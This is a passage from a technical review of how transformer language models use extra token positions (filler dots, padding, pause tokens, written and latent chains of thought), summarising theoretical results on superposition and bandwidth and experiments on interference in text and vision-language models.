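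The main example is a layer that takes m features and computes, for every pair, whether both are active. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, which would require about 500 billion neurons for a million features. The alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it fires whenever two or more of them are active. A later layer then checks a given pair by averaging all the neurons connected to both features. Some of those neurons fire wrongly because a third feature in their subset is active, but averaging makes this error small.

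If the input features are in superposition, the number of neurons only needs to grow roughly as √m, ignoring powers of log m, which can be large. When each input has its own dimension, the proof sketch requires a number of neurons proportional to the eighth power of log m, which is about 1.3 billion for a million features before any constant factor. The result describes how the number of neurons grows with m, and it doesn't show that a layer of realistic size could do this.

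The number of features active at once, s, matters more for extra tokens. In the same proof sketch, the bound on the error grows as s²/√d for a given m, where d is the number of neurons. Splitting the active features between two positions would divide this bound by four, but it would divide the noise in the storage example above by only 1.4. Both figures depend on simplifying assumptions, and the first applies to an upper limit on the error, not the error itself. Still, they suggest that crowding features into one position hurts computation more than storage.

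Errors can also build up from layer to layer, possibly exponentially. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by placing an error-correction layer after each layer that computes. The network then needs twice as many layers as the circuit it imitates, and its width has to grow as about m^(2/3). If real models do something similar, interference takes up layers that could otherwise carry out dependent steps. A less crowded position would need less correction, leaving more layers for those steps, so a gain that looked like extra serial depth could come from reduced interference. The evidence for error correction in language models is thin. Hänni and colleagues mention an experiment in which slightly altering GPT-2 small's internal state hardly changed its output, but they call this weak evidence.

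In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove limits that no such construction can beat. Their simplest argument is based on counting the possible functions a network might have to compute. There are 1,000! ways to rearrange 1,000 features, and the weights need about 8,500 bits to specify which one the network carries out. A square layer with n neurons has n² weights, so at one bit per weight, even this simple task needs at least 93 neurons.

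In general, computing m′ output features takes at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons, even if the network is allowed to be wrong on some inputs. So n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although they can store exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also describe an error-free network that comes close to the limit, with about √m′ · log m′ neurons.

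Extra tokens can't relax the limit on parameters, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A hundred dots add no new weights in which to store another fact or operation. The counting argument applies to any procedure whose behaviour depends on stored parameters, including a transformer with dots. More positions can, however, reduce the number of features active together at each one. In Adler and Shavit's construction, allowing v active inputs multiplies the resources needed by a factor that grows as v·2ᵛ, which is 8 for two inputs and 2,048 for eight. At least for this method, four positions with two active inputs each would need far fewer resources than one position with eight. Networks need not be built this way, and Adler and Shavit list the exponential growth among their limitations.

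Both papers also cover only features that are either on or off, in networks without attention. An atomic number isn't obviously that kind of feature. But one part of the theory does seem to occur in practice. Adler and Shavit assign each output a group of neurons that overlaps with other outputs' groups, and route the relevant inputs to it. They report that later work found the same arrangement in small networks after ordinary training.

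Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with *random* weights already represents every pairwise combination of its inputs. A researcher looking inside a model could therefore read a combination such as "tungsten and carbon" from a position where the model never uses it.

### What padding adds

Complexity theorists call filler tokens padding, and let their number grow with the length of the input. Researchers already knew that a padded transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that it can solve all of them with polynomially many padding tokens.

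The proof turns each problem into a logical formula about positions in the input. A formula might state that for some positions i and j, the numbers there add up to zero. With an input of 12 numbers, there are 144 possible pairs of i and j, and the construction assigns one blank token to each pair, like the dots in the 3SUM example. For an input of length n, a formula with k variables needs about nᵏ blanks and one layer for each level of nesting. Each blank holds one case, so the model doesn't have to keep track of all the cases at one position.

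Padding adds no serial depth. Merrill and Sabharwal add depth without adding parameters by having the model repeat a block of layers. If the number of repetitions grows as log n, a padded transformer can solve problems believed to lie outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) gives the first proof that padding with pause tokens makes a fixed-depth transformer more powerful, for models whose vectors have a length proportional to log n. If each number in those vectors has a fixed number of bits, the model without pause tokens can compute only some of the functions in AC⁰, the weaker class without counting gates. Adding polynomially many pause tokens lets it compute all of them. With about log n bits per number, pause tokens raise the model's power to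 that of TC⁰.

London and Kanade also trained two-layer models to compute parity. The models learned this with pause tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that numerical precision and depth mainly determine how much a padded transformer can do. With constant precision and fixed depth, a padded transformer can't compute anything outside AC⁰, however many padding tokens it has.

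These theorems are about capacity, not interference. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised model in which a layer can select individual values from the residual stream before normalisation, and they note that this lets the layer read each value without interference from the others. Padding still helps in this model because a single position can't carry out enough separate checks.

The theory is also hard to apply because it can require many tokens. A formula with three variables and an input of 100 tokens needs about a million blanks. As with the serial-depth theorems, training may fail to find the weights that the proofs construct.

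### Communication as the scarce resource

Adding positions doesn't help if the model can't move enough information between them. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of that limit, called the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). It ignores layers and the difficulty of computing, and measures only how much information has to pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part.

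The model splits the input into a prefix and a suffix. One function takes only the prefix and sends a summary of *a* bits across the split, where *a* is the prefix bandwidth. It can't adapt the summary to the suffix, just as an early position in a language model can't use later text. A second function sends up to *b* prefix tokens across unchanged, where *b* is the attention bandwidth. It can use the suffix to select relevant tokens, but it must evaluate each prefix token separately. A third function receives the summary, the selected tokens and the whole suffix, and must output the right answer. The functions can be of any complexity, and the method must work wherever the input is split.

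A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise. Finding the item at a given place in a list is easy because one attended token carries the answer, while deciding whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros is hard. For example, suppose a 16-bit string is cut in the middle and only a three-bit summary of the first half may cross. The first half can contain anything from zero to eight ones, which makes nine cases, but three bits allow only eight messages, so two cases must share a message, say four ones and five ones. If the second half has four ones, the totals are eight, which is not a majority, and nine, which is, so the method gets one of them wrong. The full proof also handles attention by filling the prefixes with shared tokens that use up the attention bandwidth without telling the cases apart.

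This order of difficulty is quite different from that of the serial-depth theorems. Majority takes a single gate in TC⁰, so limited depth doesn't explain why a model would fail at it. Composing permutations of five books is the standard example of a serial problem, but it is easy in BAPO because the order of the books at the cut is one of 120 possibilities, which fits into seven bits, and BAPO doesn't limit the computation on either side. The tungsten question is also easy, because two attended tokens are enough, so BAPO can't explain why a model would do better on it with extra tokens. The BAPO paper stresses that a model may still fail at an easy problem for other reasons.

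In tests with 100 instances per length, Schnabel and colleagues found that versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini without reasoning mostly did well on easy problems and badly on hard ones. At length 200, even the large models did no better than guessing on the hard problems. With hotel reviews, models likewise found the one negative review much more reliably than they decided whether most reviews were positive, although a baseline model could judge each review separately. These results fit a small limit on internal communication, but they don't show that communication failed, because deciding a majority requires judging every review and finding an exception may not.

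Written steps reduce the amount of information that has to cross the cut at any one time. Schnabel and colleagues prove that with a chain of thought, a bandwidth of two bits and three tokens is enough to solve any problem a computer can solve on inputs up to a given length. Their method simulates a Turing machine, and each step needs only the machine's state and the symbol it is reading. In this version of the communication account, chains help because the model can communicate a little at a time, even where serial depth isn't the problem.

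*Reasoning about Reasoning* proves lower bounds on the number of reasoning tokens a model needs at constant bandwidth. The proof constructs two inputs that have different answers but whose differences stay hidden at every step unless the chain is long enough. With a shorter chain, the model writes the same tokens for both inputs and gives the same answer.

| Problem | Reasoning tokens needed at constant bandwidth | Tokens used by a known method |
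|---|---|---|
| Majority of n bits | At least proportional to n | Proportional to n log n |
| Whether any two of n numbers add up to zero with the last number, modulo m | At least proportional to n | Proportional to n |
| Whether a path connects two points in a network with n points and m one-way links | At least proportional to m | Proportional to n² |
| Following k pointers through a list of n | No comparable bound | k |

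The pointer problem is hard to answer directly if k grows with n, but a chain needs only one token per pointer, however long the list is. So a hard problem doesn't always require a chain as long as its input.

The known methods in the table also satisfy a rule that *Reasoning about Reasoning* adds to the original model. The prefix summary must be something that a model with the same limited bandwidth could compute. The original model does not limit computation, so without this rule a chain could copy out the input a second time. Wherever the cut falls, one side would then have a complete copy and could solve the problem by itself and send the answer across as a single bit, even for problems that no computer can solve. The lower bounds hold with or without the rule.

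With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 fell to chance on the first three problems as the inputs grew to about 100 items. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and its number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. A visible chain limited to 50 or 100 words closed only part of the gap on the second and third problems, while 200 words were enough for the longest inputs. The linear growth agrees with the theory, but it would also appear if the model went through the items one by one out of habit. Majority shows how much habit matters. When asked to count step by step in its visible answer, GPT-5.2 often refused or jumped to a wrong total, although it was well able to write a chain that would have worked.

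Filler tokens don't help in BAPO. The suffix side already has the number and content of the dots, so it can reconstruct them, and any method that works with dots works equally well without them. This follows from limiting the *total* information that crosses the cut. But in the padding constructions, each blank fetches its own items from the input, so adding blanks increases the total amount fetched. A gain from filler on the second problem in the table would therefore suggest that the limit applies to each position separately, at least for inputs too long to fit within a fixed total.

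The cause of the limit is also unknown, but it may be interference. If attention brings many items into a single vector, they may overlap until the model can no longer tell them apart, which would look like low bandwidth from the outside. In that case, wider vectors should help, according to the √(k/d) estimate. Larger models did better in tests by Schnabel and colleagues, but all of them still declined on hard problems. The researchers suspect that adding layers, heads or dimensions may not directly increase bandwidth. They suggest that a low limit might be useful, because a model that passes on only a little of its input may generalise better.

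## Small models trained for the purpose

Researchers train a model on a task whose steps they can count, then vary the tokens between the question and the answer, to study what models learn in training rather than what proofs show they can compute.

### Dots in place of written sums

Pfau and colleagues trained transformers with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million 3SUM problems. The chain of thought listed the sum of every pair of tuples in a fixed order, but if a third tuple cancelled a pair, it named that tuple instead of the sum. Half of the training examples contained this chain, and the other half had dots instead. Other models were trained to answer immediately, and went through the data 25 times, compared with five for the first models.

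The models could learn the task without dots when the problems had six tuples of three digits. With twelve tuples, models given dots still answered every test problem correctly, while models that answered immediately, without dots, scored 66%, which Pfau and colleagues regard as close to random.

In the other task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts the pairs of tuples that add up to zero, but an unknown offset has been added to every digit. Only the last token of the question shows which of ten sets of offsets applies. The model can't recover the original digits at the positions where the tuples first appear, because its computation there can't use later tokens. The filler repeats the altered tuples, with a dot after each. This adds no information, but the repeated tuples come after the token that identifies the offsets, so the model can decode each one at its own position.

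| Task | Chain of thought | Filler | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM with twelve tuples | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 2SUM-Transform | 95.1% | 93.6% | 78.7% |

The figures for 2SUM-Transform are the best of five runs, because results varied a lot. A model that always gave the most common count would score 63%.

On both tasks, a trained model can do almost as well without written intermediate results as with them, but only if its training included them. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on lists of fourteen tuples, no better than models that answered immediately.

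The kind of chain also mattered. Pfau and colleagues tried a more human-like chain that looks for three tuples whose first digits cancel and only then checks their other digits. In eight of nine runs, models trained on a mixture of these chains and dots did no better with dots than models without dots. In the ninth run, on lists of ten, the model scored above 95%, but it still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly used them.

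The fixed order probably explains the difference. In the chain of pair sums, the tenth entry always concerns the same pair, and the model can compute it from the question without reading earlier entries. By learning to predict that entry, the model learns a calculation for the tenth position that still works when a dot replaces the entry. In the human-like chain, what appears at a given position depends on the results of earlier checks. Most written reasoning resembles this second chain, so ordinary text may be a poor way to teach a model to use filler.

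#### What the dots may be passing on

To find out whether the dots held useful results, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. The lists had fourteen tuples, which make 91 pairs, and the model had originally trained with 184 dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 110 dots, or 60% of the original number. A control model, trained on single-digit lists solvable without dots, needed at most 2% of its dots to reach 100% accuracy.

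This is good evidence that the dots hold results that the answer depends on, but it doesn't show whether the dots use information from one another. They don't need to in the algorithm that Pfau and colleagues propose. However, accuracy would also rise with the number of dots if each dot added its result to a running record from earlier dots. Blocking attention between dots while still letting them attend to the question could distinguish these explanations, but Pfau and colleagues did not do this. Brauer and colleagues report that filler positions in DeepSeek V3 do attend to earlier ones, which makes the running record plausible.

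The experiments with longer tuples are relevant to the interference account. With lists of eight, dots helped only once each tuple had six digits. Lengthening the tuples doesn't change the number of pairs, which stays at 28, or add sequential steps, but each sum takes up more room. This suggests that the answer position lacks room to hold the sums, as well as enough attention lookups to fetch them. The cause could still be a simple shortage of capacity rather than interference, and longer tuples may also make rough guesses less reliable.

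Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied the logit lens to a model of the same size. This method translates internal states into the vocabulary tokens they most resemble. At the dots, the first two layers mostly gave numbers from the problem and its chain of thought. The dot began to appear at the third layer and ranked first at the fourth, often with a number from the missing chain ranked second. Bharadwaj concludes that the model does its reasoning in the early layers and then overwrites it with dots.

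The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Finding a number at a dot doesn't show that the answer depended on it. Half of the training examples contained written chains, so the second-ranked numbers may only show what the model would have written in that format. Bharadwaj also recovered whole chains by choosing the highest-ranked token other than a dot at each step, but the model then read that token back, which turned the filler into an ordinary written chain. His lists had only seven tuples, and models in the experiments by Pfau and colleagues solved lists of six without any dots.

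### Paths assembled from pieces

A model can also learn to use spare positions that nobody added for the purpose. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find paths in trees. It had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Each tree has 16 numbered points. The model receives a list of the links, a goal (a point at the end of a branch) and the root, and must write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

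The difficult part is choosing a branch at a fork, because the model has to find which one contains the goal. Going up from the goal is easier because each point has only one parent, so writing the path in that direction would need only one lookup per token. But the model has to start at the root, so it must do most of the search before it writes the first step.

The model does this as follows:

1. In the first layer, attention copies the upper end of each link to the position of its lower end, so that one position holds the complete link. It also copies the goal to the final position, where the model will produce its next token.
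2. In each later layer, the final position looks for the link whose lower end is the point it has just reached, and copies the upper end. Five layers can therefore climb five links.
3. Meanwhile, other positions climb from other points in the tree. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions registers. They are commas, or tokens whose information the model has already copied elsewhere.
4. In the last two layers, the final position reads the pieces of path at the registers and joins them to its own.

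Suppose the final position has climbed from 12 through 7 and 3 to 9 by the fourth layer, while a register has climbed from 9 through 14 and 1 to 5. Joining the two pieces gives a path of six links. Climbing those links one at a time would take seven layers, one for the initial copying and one for each link, but the model has only six layers.

The registers come before the goal in the text, so they start without information about which path the model will need. Each register's starting point depends mainly on its position in the text. The register at position 36, for example, usually starts from point 6, unless that point has not appeared yet or has no link leading down from it. Early positions can therefore do useful work before the question is complete, as long as the tree is already in the text.

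To confirm that the model climbs the tree, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with its output for another tree, chosen so that the head should find the same point in both. Performance stayed nearly unchanged for paths of up to five links, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

Brinkmann and colleagues first tested the registers with an attention knockout. Attention gives each earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights. Setting a register's score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the final position can't read it. They did this in both of the last two layers, because information blocked in only one could arrive through the other. This showed which registers a prediction depended on in their example trees.

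The main test, activation patching, replaced the states at the registers after the fourth layer with states from another tree and measured how far the model's preference for the correct next point fell. Nothing changed for paths of up to four links, and very little for five. The effect was large for longer paths, so the model does depend on the stored pieces for those paths. It also favours points that lead further down the tree, which is a useful guess when the goal is far away.

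These registers help because they save serial depth, which is not part of either account in its pure form. Each register can climb without results from the others, and only the final position has to combine the pieces. The knockout and the patching both interfere with this last transfer, which must be part of even an interference account. Neither gives any evidence that climbing from two points at one position would cause errors. The closest parallel is the pairwise method for the book puzzle, where extra parallel work replaces some of the sequential steps.

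Brinkmann and colleagues studied the mechanism only for trees whose links appear in order from the bottom up. Preliminary observations of other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different registers.

### Written values that later steps use

In the tree model and the 3SUM models, results reach the answer through attention. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) examined results that a model writes down and reads back. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, on multiplication and on a puzzle about grids of numbers. For most problem sizes, they generated 100,000 problems and used nine tenths for training.

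In the grid puzzle, a path runs from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down, and the model must find the largest sum any such path can have. The chain of thought records the best sum for a path to each cell. If the top row starts with 15 and 5 and the row below with 41 and 61, the best sums are 15, 20, 56 and 117. The last is 61 plus the larger of 20 and 56.

The model's accuracy was close to perfect with a chain of thought, but without one it began to struggle at three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers. Removing words such as "carry" and "digit" from the chains and training on the remaining numbers and symbols did little harm and sometimes helped, so readable sentences contribute little on this task.

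Zhu and colleagues then tested whether later steps use the written numbers. They changed one number in a finished chain, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In one case, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in the multiplication of 8,493 by 7. The model gave 59,471, the answer expected if it used the changed carry, instead of 59,451.

For four-digit multiplication, the final answer matched the altered calculation in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, and the rate was higher for the grid puzzle. In about half of the failures (1,291), the model took a shortcut. When multiplying by 1, for example, it copied the other number and ignored an altered carry. In most of the rest, it added the partial products incorrectly (767) or wrote partial products that did not match the digits before them (496).

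This result directly supports the communication account. If the written numbers only kept calculations apart, we would not expect changing one of them to change the later steps in exactly this way. But the training chains taught the model to work like this. Zhu and colleagues also included no condition with filler, so the experiment shows that the model uses the values, but not how much of the gain over immediate answers would remain if it had the same number of positions without them.

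#### How much work fits between two tokens

The values need not be text either. Zhu and colleagues replaced each step in multiplication with one latent token, a vector that represents each digit with ten entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0. Accuracy was almost the same as with the full chain. In the grid puzzle, where each latent token had to hold a larger number, accuracy fell by 9% on four-by-five grids. The model had to do the same number of additions as before, but it had to produce all the digits of each sum in one pass instead of one at a time.

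For five-by-five grids, they then merged neighbouring latent tokens, which reduced the chain from 25 tokens to nine. The model now needed up to three operations to get from one token to the next, each comparing two sums and adding a number to the larger. To see whether it succeeded, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the next value from the model's internal state. Merging had little effect on the probes' accuracy for values with one or two digits, but accuracy on larger values fell almost to zero.

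Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a limit on the complexity of the computation between tokens. The limit could be serial depth, because some of the merged operations may need the results of others. The probes could read the next value only from about layer 20 onwards, which may leave too few layers for more operations. But the probes showed the same rise around layer 20 without merging, so the model may prepare its output there regardless of how much computation comes first.

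The failure on large values looks more like a shortage of capacity, since longer numbers take up more room, but the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of depth. Every number in the grid is below 100, so one- and two-digit sums occur only near the top left corner. Larger values occur further along, after more operations and more chances for earlier errors to spread.

Interference could also explain the limit the experiment found, because the merged positions have to handle several similar sums at once. The experiment doesn't identify the cause. Testing for interference would require a version with equally difficult but dissimilar calculations. Another version could add blank positions before each merged token, which would give the model more room but no more layers. If accuracy recovered, a shortage of depth would be a less likely cause, although a wider computation can sometimes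 save layers.

### Results passed on as vectors

A training method called Coconut gradually replaces written steps with internal vectors. The model's state at the end of one pass becomes the input to the next, so each step can pass on much more information than a single token while still adding serial depth. In theory, these are the most favorable conditions for the communication account.

A trained model can have a channel for passing information between steps and still get its answers almost entirely without it. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports that removing the latent vectors that form this channel changed predictions by at most 1.0%. The models included a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 17,886 questions about routes through a network.

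*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) uses a different training method and finds that steps depend on earlier ones in a two-layer GPT-2 trained from scratch. Accuracy stayed at 99% when up to eight of the early vectors were replaced with noise, as long as the original last vector was restored just before the answer. The early vectors were needed only to build the last one. In this model, each step contributes to the next and the answer position draws mostly on the last vector, whereas in 3SUM it can collect results from many dots.

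*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) provides a useful control for such experiments. The control keeps Coconut's extra positions and training schedule but replaces the vectors from earlier passes with learned vectors that only mark each position. Any pattern that also appears in the control can't be evidence that passing results between steps is the cause.

### Pause tokens and what later work changed

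*Think before you speak* reported the first encouraging results for trained filler. It pretrained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, with pause tokens inserted at random places, amounting to 10% of the length. During fine-tuning and testing, it placed 10 or 50 pause tokens before the answer.

The larger model improved on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given text, and by up to 8 on CommonSenseQA. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When the researchers added pauses only during fine-tuning, scores rose by less on about five tasks and stayed the same or fell on the rest. So even for general text, learning to use extra positions seemed to take a lot of training.

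Either extra capacity or reduced interference could explain these gains, but the experiments did not test which. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) later introduced a method that lets a model trigger pauses where its predictions are uncertain.

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) also found no benefit from pauses added only in fine-tuning. On the MATH-500 benchmark, pauses lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 82.4% to 78.6%, and two smaller models also did worse. But the unmodified Qwen3-8B produced about 1,205 tokens per problem, against 142 with pauses. The comparison is therefore partly between pauses and written reasoning, so it is weak evidence on whether pauses improve on an immediate answer.

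The same researchers had more success with 64 new tokens that have no meaning at first. During part of the training, the model processes a written chain followed by a sequence of these tokens, but it can't attend to the chain when producing the answer, so any useful information in the chain has to pass through the new tokens. The model then learns to produce them from the question alone, and reinforcement learning improves the sequences further. Qwen3-8B reached 90.8% on MATH-500 this way, using an average of 144 tokens per problem, compared with 92.6% and 1,671 tokens for a model trained to reason in words.

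This shows that extensive pretraining with special tokens isn't always necessary. These tokens differ from filler because the model selects each one and then takes it as input, so the sequence can carry results from one pass to the next. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, which suggests that their order matters, although the drop could also be because the model had never trained on shuffled sequences.

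Pauses can also change what a model learns at the positions around them. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) examines Qwen3-0.6B after fine-tuning on 3,000 arithmetic problems with a pause between reasoning steps. A linear probe recovered the current step from the full stop before the pause with 28.2% accuracy, about twice as high as after training without pauses. The proposed reason is that the model normally has to predict the first word of the next step from the full stop's vector. A pause after the full stop removes that requirement, so training can use the vector to summarise the reasoning instead.

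On this explanation, the pause helps even if the model computes nothing there. As with interference, two uses compete for one vector, but here they compete during training. *Think before you speak* had already checked for benefits of this general kind by pretraining a model with pauses, then fine-tuning and testing it without them. Clear gains remained on only two of the nine tasks, so most of the improvement in that study probably depended on having the extra positions when the model answered.

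## Experiments that create interference on purpose

Research on human multitasking gives a reason to expect two lookups to overlap much more than chance would produce, because learning tends to reuse one representation for several tasks. Chance alone would produce little overlap, since a vector with thousands of dimensions has ample room for both.

### Why people do one thing at a time

Psychologists used to explain why we struggle to do two demanding things at once by comparing the mind to a computer with a single processor. The neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen doubts this explanation. In a talk covered by the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Crossroads*, he said it didn't seem right that a brain with billions of neurons can't do two sums with two-digit numbers at once.

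Musslick and Cohen (2021) argue in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* that the limit comes from shared representations. Their main example is a small network that can name the colour of a printed word and read the word aloud. It then learns to indicate the word with a hand movement. The quickest way to learn this is to connect the word representation it already uses for reading to the hand movement.

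Suppose the word "green" appears in red ink, and the network has to name the colour and point to the word at the same time. The two tasks interfere even though they use different inputs and different responses. Pointing activates the representation of the word, and naming the colour activates speech. Reading the word aloud uses both, so "green" also reaches the speech output and competes with "red".

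The network could avoid the conflict by learning a second representation of the word just for pointing, which takes more training, or by doing the tasks one at a time. Musslick and Cohen suggest that people mostly do one task at a time because sharing representations lets them learn new tasks quickly. They also cite work showing that even modest sharing can drastically reduce the number of tasks a network can do at once, and that the effect depends on the number of layers.

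A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so its lookups for tungsten and carbon could well share representations in this way. But unlike the small network, it could avoid a conflict without doing them in sequence, by doing them in parallel at different positions.

### Mixed-up objects in pictures

Vision has a similar difficulty, known as the binding problem. If one set of neurons represents colour for every object in view, a red car next to a grey house activates the neurons for both red and grey, and those activations don't show which colour belongs to the car. People deal with this by attending to one object at a time. When they have to judge a scene very quickly, they sometimes see combinations that aren't there.

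In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) found similar errors in models that take images as well as text. They asked GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find a target among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle among red circles, the models were always right, regardless of the number of circles. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. The number of objects alone can't explain the errors, since it made no difference in the easier search.

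In another test, Campbell and colleagues asked the models to describe every object in a scene. They counted the scene's "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets.

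In a counting test, accuracy was high up to about five objects and fell sharply from six. Accuracy was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when they all looked the same. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference as well. But the prompt asked the models to describe each object before giving the total, and it is also easier to lose one's place in a row of identical objects.

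The search prompts also included an instruction to describe each shape before answering, but the models still made these errors. If interference was the cause, plain written steps evidently didn't remove it.

Separating the objects in the input did help. In a visual analogy task, models had to decide which of two pairs of objects was related in the same way as a source pair, for example by having the same shape but different colours. When each pair had its own image instead of sharing one, GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 91% to 99% on the analogies and from 85% to 100% on listing all the objects' features. Gemini's accuracy on the analogies rose only from 56% to 60%, which could be chance with 200 problems. Separate images may also help because they show the model which objects belong together and may give it more tokens for each object.

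### Pointing at one object at a time

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) traced binding errors to failures in a system that models use to track objects by location. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can avoid these errors by giving each object's coordinates before it answers.

They first showed that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, represents colour and shape separately. Its vectors for a red L and a red T were moderately similar, as we would expect if both contain the same "red". The full pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with this scheme, and at 0.63 with one that gives each combination of colour and shape an unrelated vector. When the model searched for a target, it attended mainly to objects that shared one feature with the target. This is good evidence that shared features draw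 attention to the wrong objects.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on 2,000 scenes of 50 objects, with at most one target in each. One copy learned to answer at once, and another learned to point to each object first by listing its coordinates, shape and colour. Both were almost perfect on scenes with a single target. With more targets, which should make the task easier, only the pointing model still did well. They also trained models on a counting task, using scenes with up to ten objects. On scenes with 11 to 15, the accuracy of the model that answered at once fell as low as 0%, while the pointing model still did well.

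This is the clearest case here of separate steps relieving interference, but the steps also pass results to later steps. In the counting format, each object has a number, so the model can find the total by copying the last number. The model that answered at once had never seen a total above ten in training, and that alone might explain its failure, even if interference played no part. Listing the objects also gave the pointing model much more to learn from in each scene.

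Two controls with dots did worse than full pointing, so extra positions alone weren't enough. In one, the model wrote a series of dots before the total. In the other, it wrote each object's shape and colour but put dots in place of the coordinates. The best results came from putting the coordinates just before the description, where they identify the object to process next. A plain dot doesn't identify an object, so the dots' failure is at most weak evidence against the interference account.

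The steps also depend on one another. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied Molmo-7B, a model already trained to point, which works through the objects in a regular order. When they replaced its attention at one object with its attention at a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between, so it was using a record of how far it had got. Even when a step is meant to isolate one object, the model needs information from earlier steps to avoid counting an object twice.

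### Two analogies in one puzzle

The most direct test on text comes from Russin and colleagues, who designed word puzzles whose words they could make more or less misleading. Each puzzle combines two analogies in a four-panel grid. In one puzzle, the analogies are library : book :: stable : horse and story : building :: layer : cake, where "story" means a floor.

| | |
|---|---|
| library, story | building, book |
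| stable, layer | ? |

The words in the top right panel are in random order, so the solver has to work out which word goes with which. Two wrong pairs also go well together, "library" with "building" and "story" with "book". The solver then picks the two missing words, "horse" and "cake", from three answer options.

The interference score measures how misleading the pairs are:

s(a₁, b₂) + s(a₂, b₁) − s(a₁, b₁) − s(a₂, b₂)

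Here a₁ and b₁ are the first two words of one analogy, a₂ and b₂ are the first two words of the other, and s is the similarity of two words according to a standard set of word vectors. In a made-up example, if the wrong pairs had similarities of 0.5 and 0.7 and the right pairs had 0.6 and 0.2, the score would be 0.4. Russin and colleagues made 60 puzzles, 30 with high positive scores and 30 with negative scores.

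#### People

The researchers tested 26 people in a first experiment and 54 in a second. In both, people were slower and less accurate on the puzzles with high scores. Some participants could press keys to separate the analogies. In the first experiment, the keys coloured the words according to one reading of the grid or the other. In the second, they showed one analogy at a time.

People who had these tools took longer and got no more puzzles right than people who saw the whole grid in black. The tools also did not significantly reduce the harm from misleading pairs. With only 13 people using the colour tool, the first experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the second had about twice as many participants and also found none.

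Some results weakly supported the original idea. People switched between readings more often on the misleading puzzles, although the difference was barely significant in each experiment. People who spent more time on the correct reading also did better, but this doesn't show that looking at it helped them, because they may have stayed on it after working out that it was correct.

#### Language models

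Russin and colleagues gave the same material to Llama models in three ways. In the single condition, a model completed one analogy. In the independent condition, it received two complete analogies one after the other, so it was clear which words belonged together. In the matrix condition, it received a text version of the grid with the words shuffled.

We can check the independent condition for interference the same way as the two lookups in the tungsten question. If neither analogy affects the other, a model that solves 80% of single analogies should solve both in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, and a lower rate would suggest interference. The three best models all did worse with two analogies than with one. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B did worse than this calculation predicts, while Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell no more than predicted.

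The calculation is approximate because analogies differ in difficulty. If every pair contained one analogy that the model always solves and one that it solves 60% of the time, its average would still be 80%, but it would solve both only 60% of the time. A small shortfall could therefore appear without interference.

In the matrix condition, accuracy fell further, and all three models did better on puzzles with low similarity scores. This effect fits the interference account, but it may have a simpler cause. A solver with unlimited capacity could still try "library" with "building" first because the words seem to belong together, and so be misled without any interference between computations. The independent condition avoids this problem. Its two analogies also occupied separate positions in the prompt, so the drop in accuracy there means that separate positions for the *input* don't always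 prevent interference.

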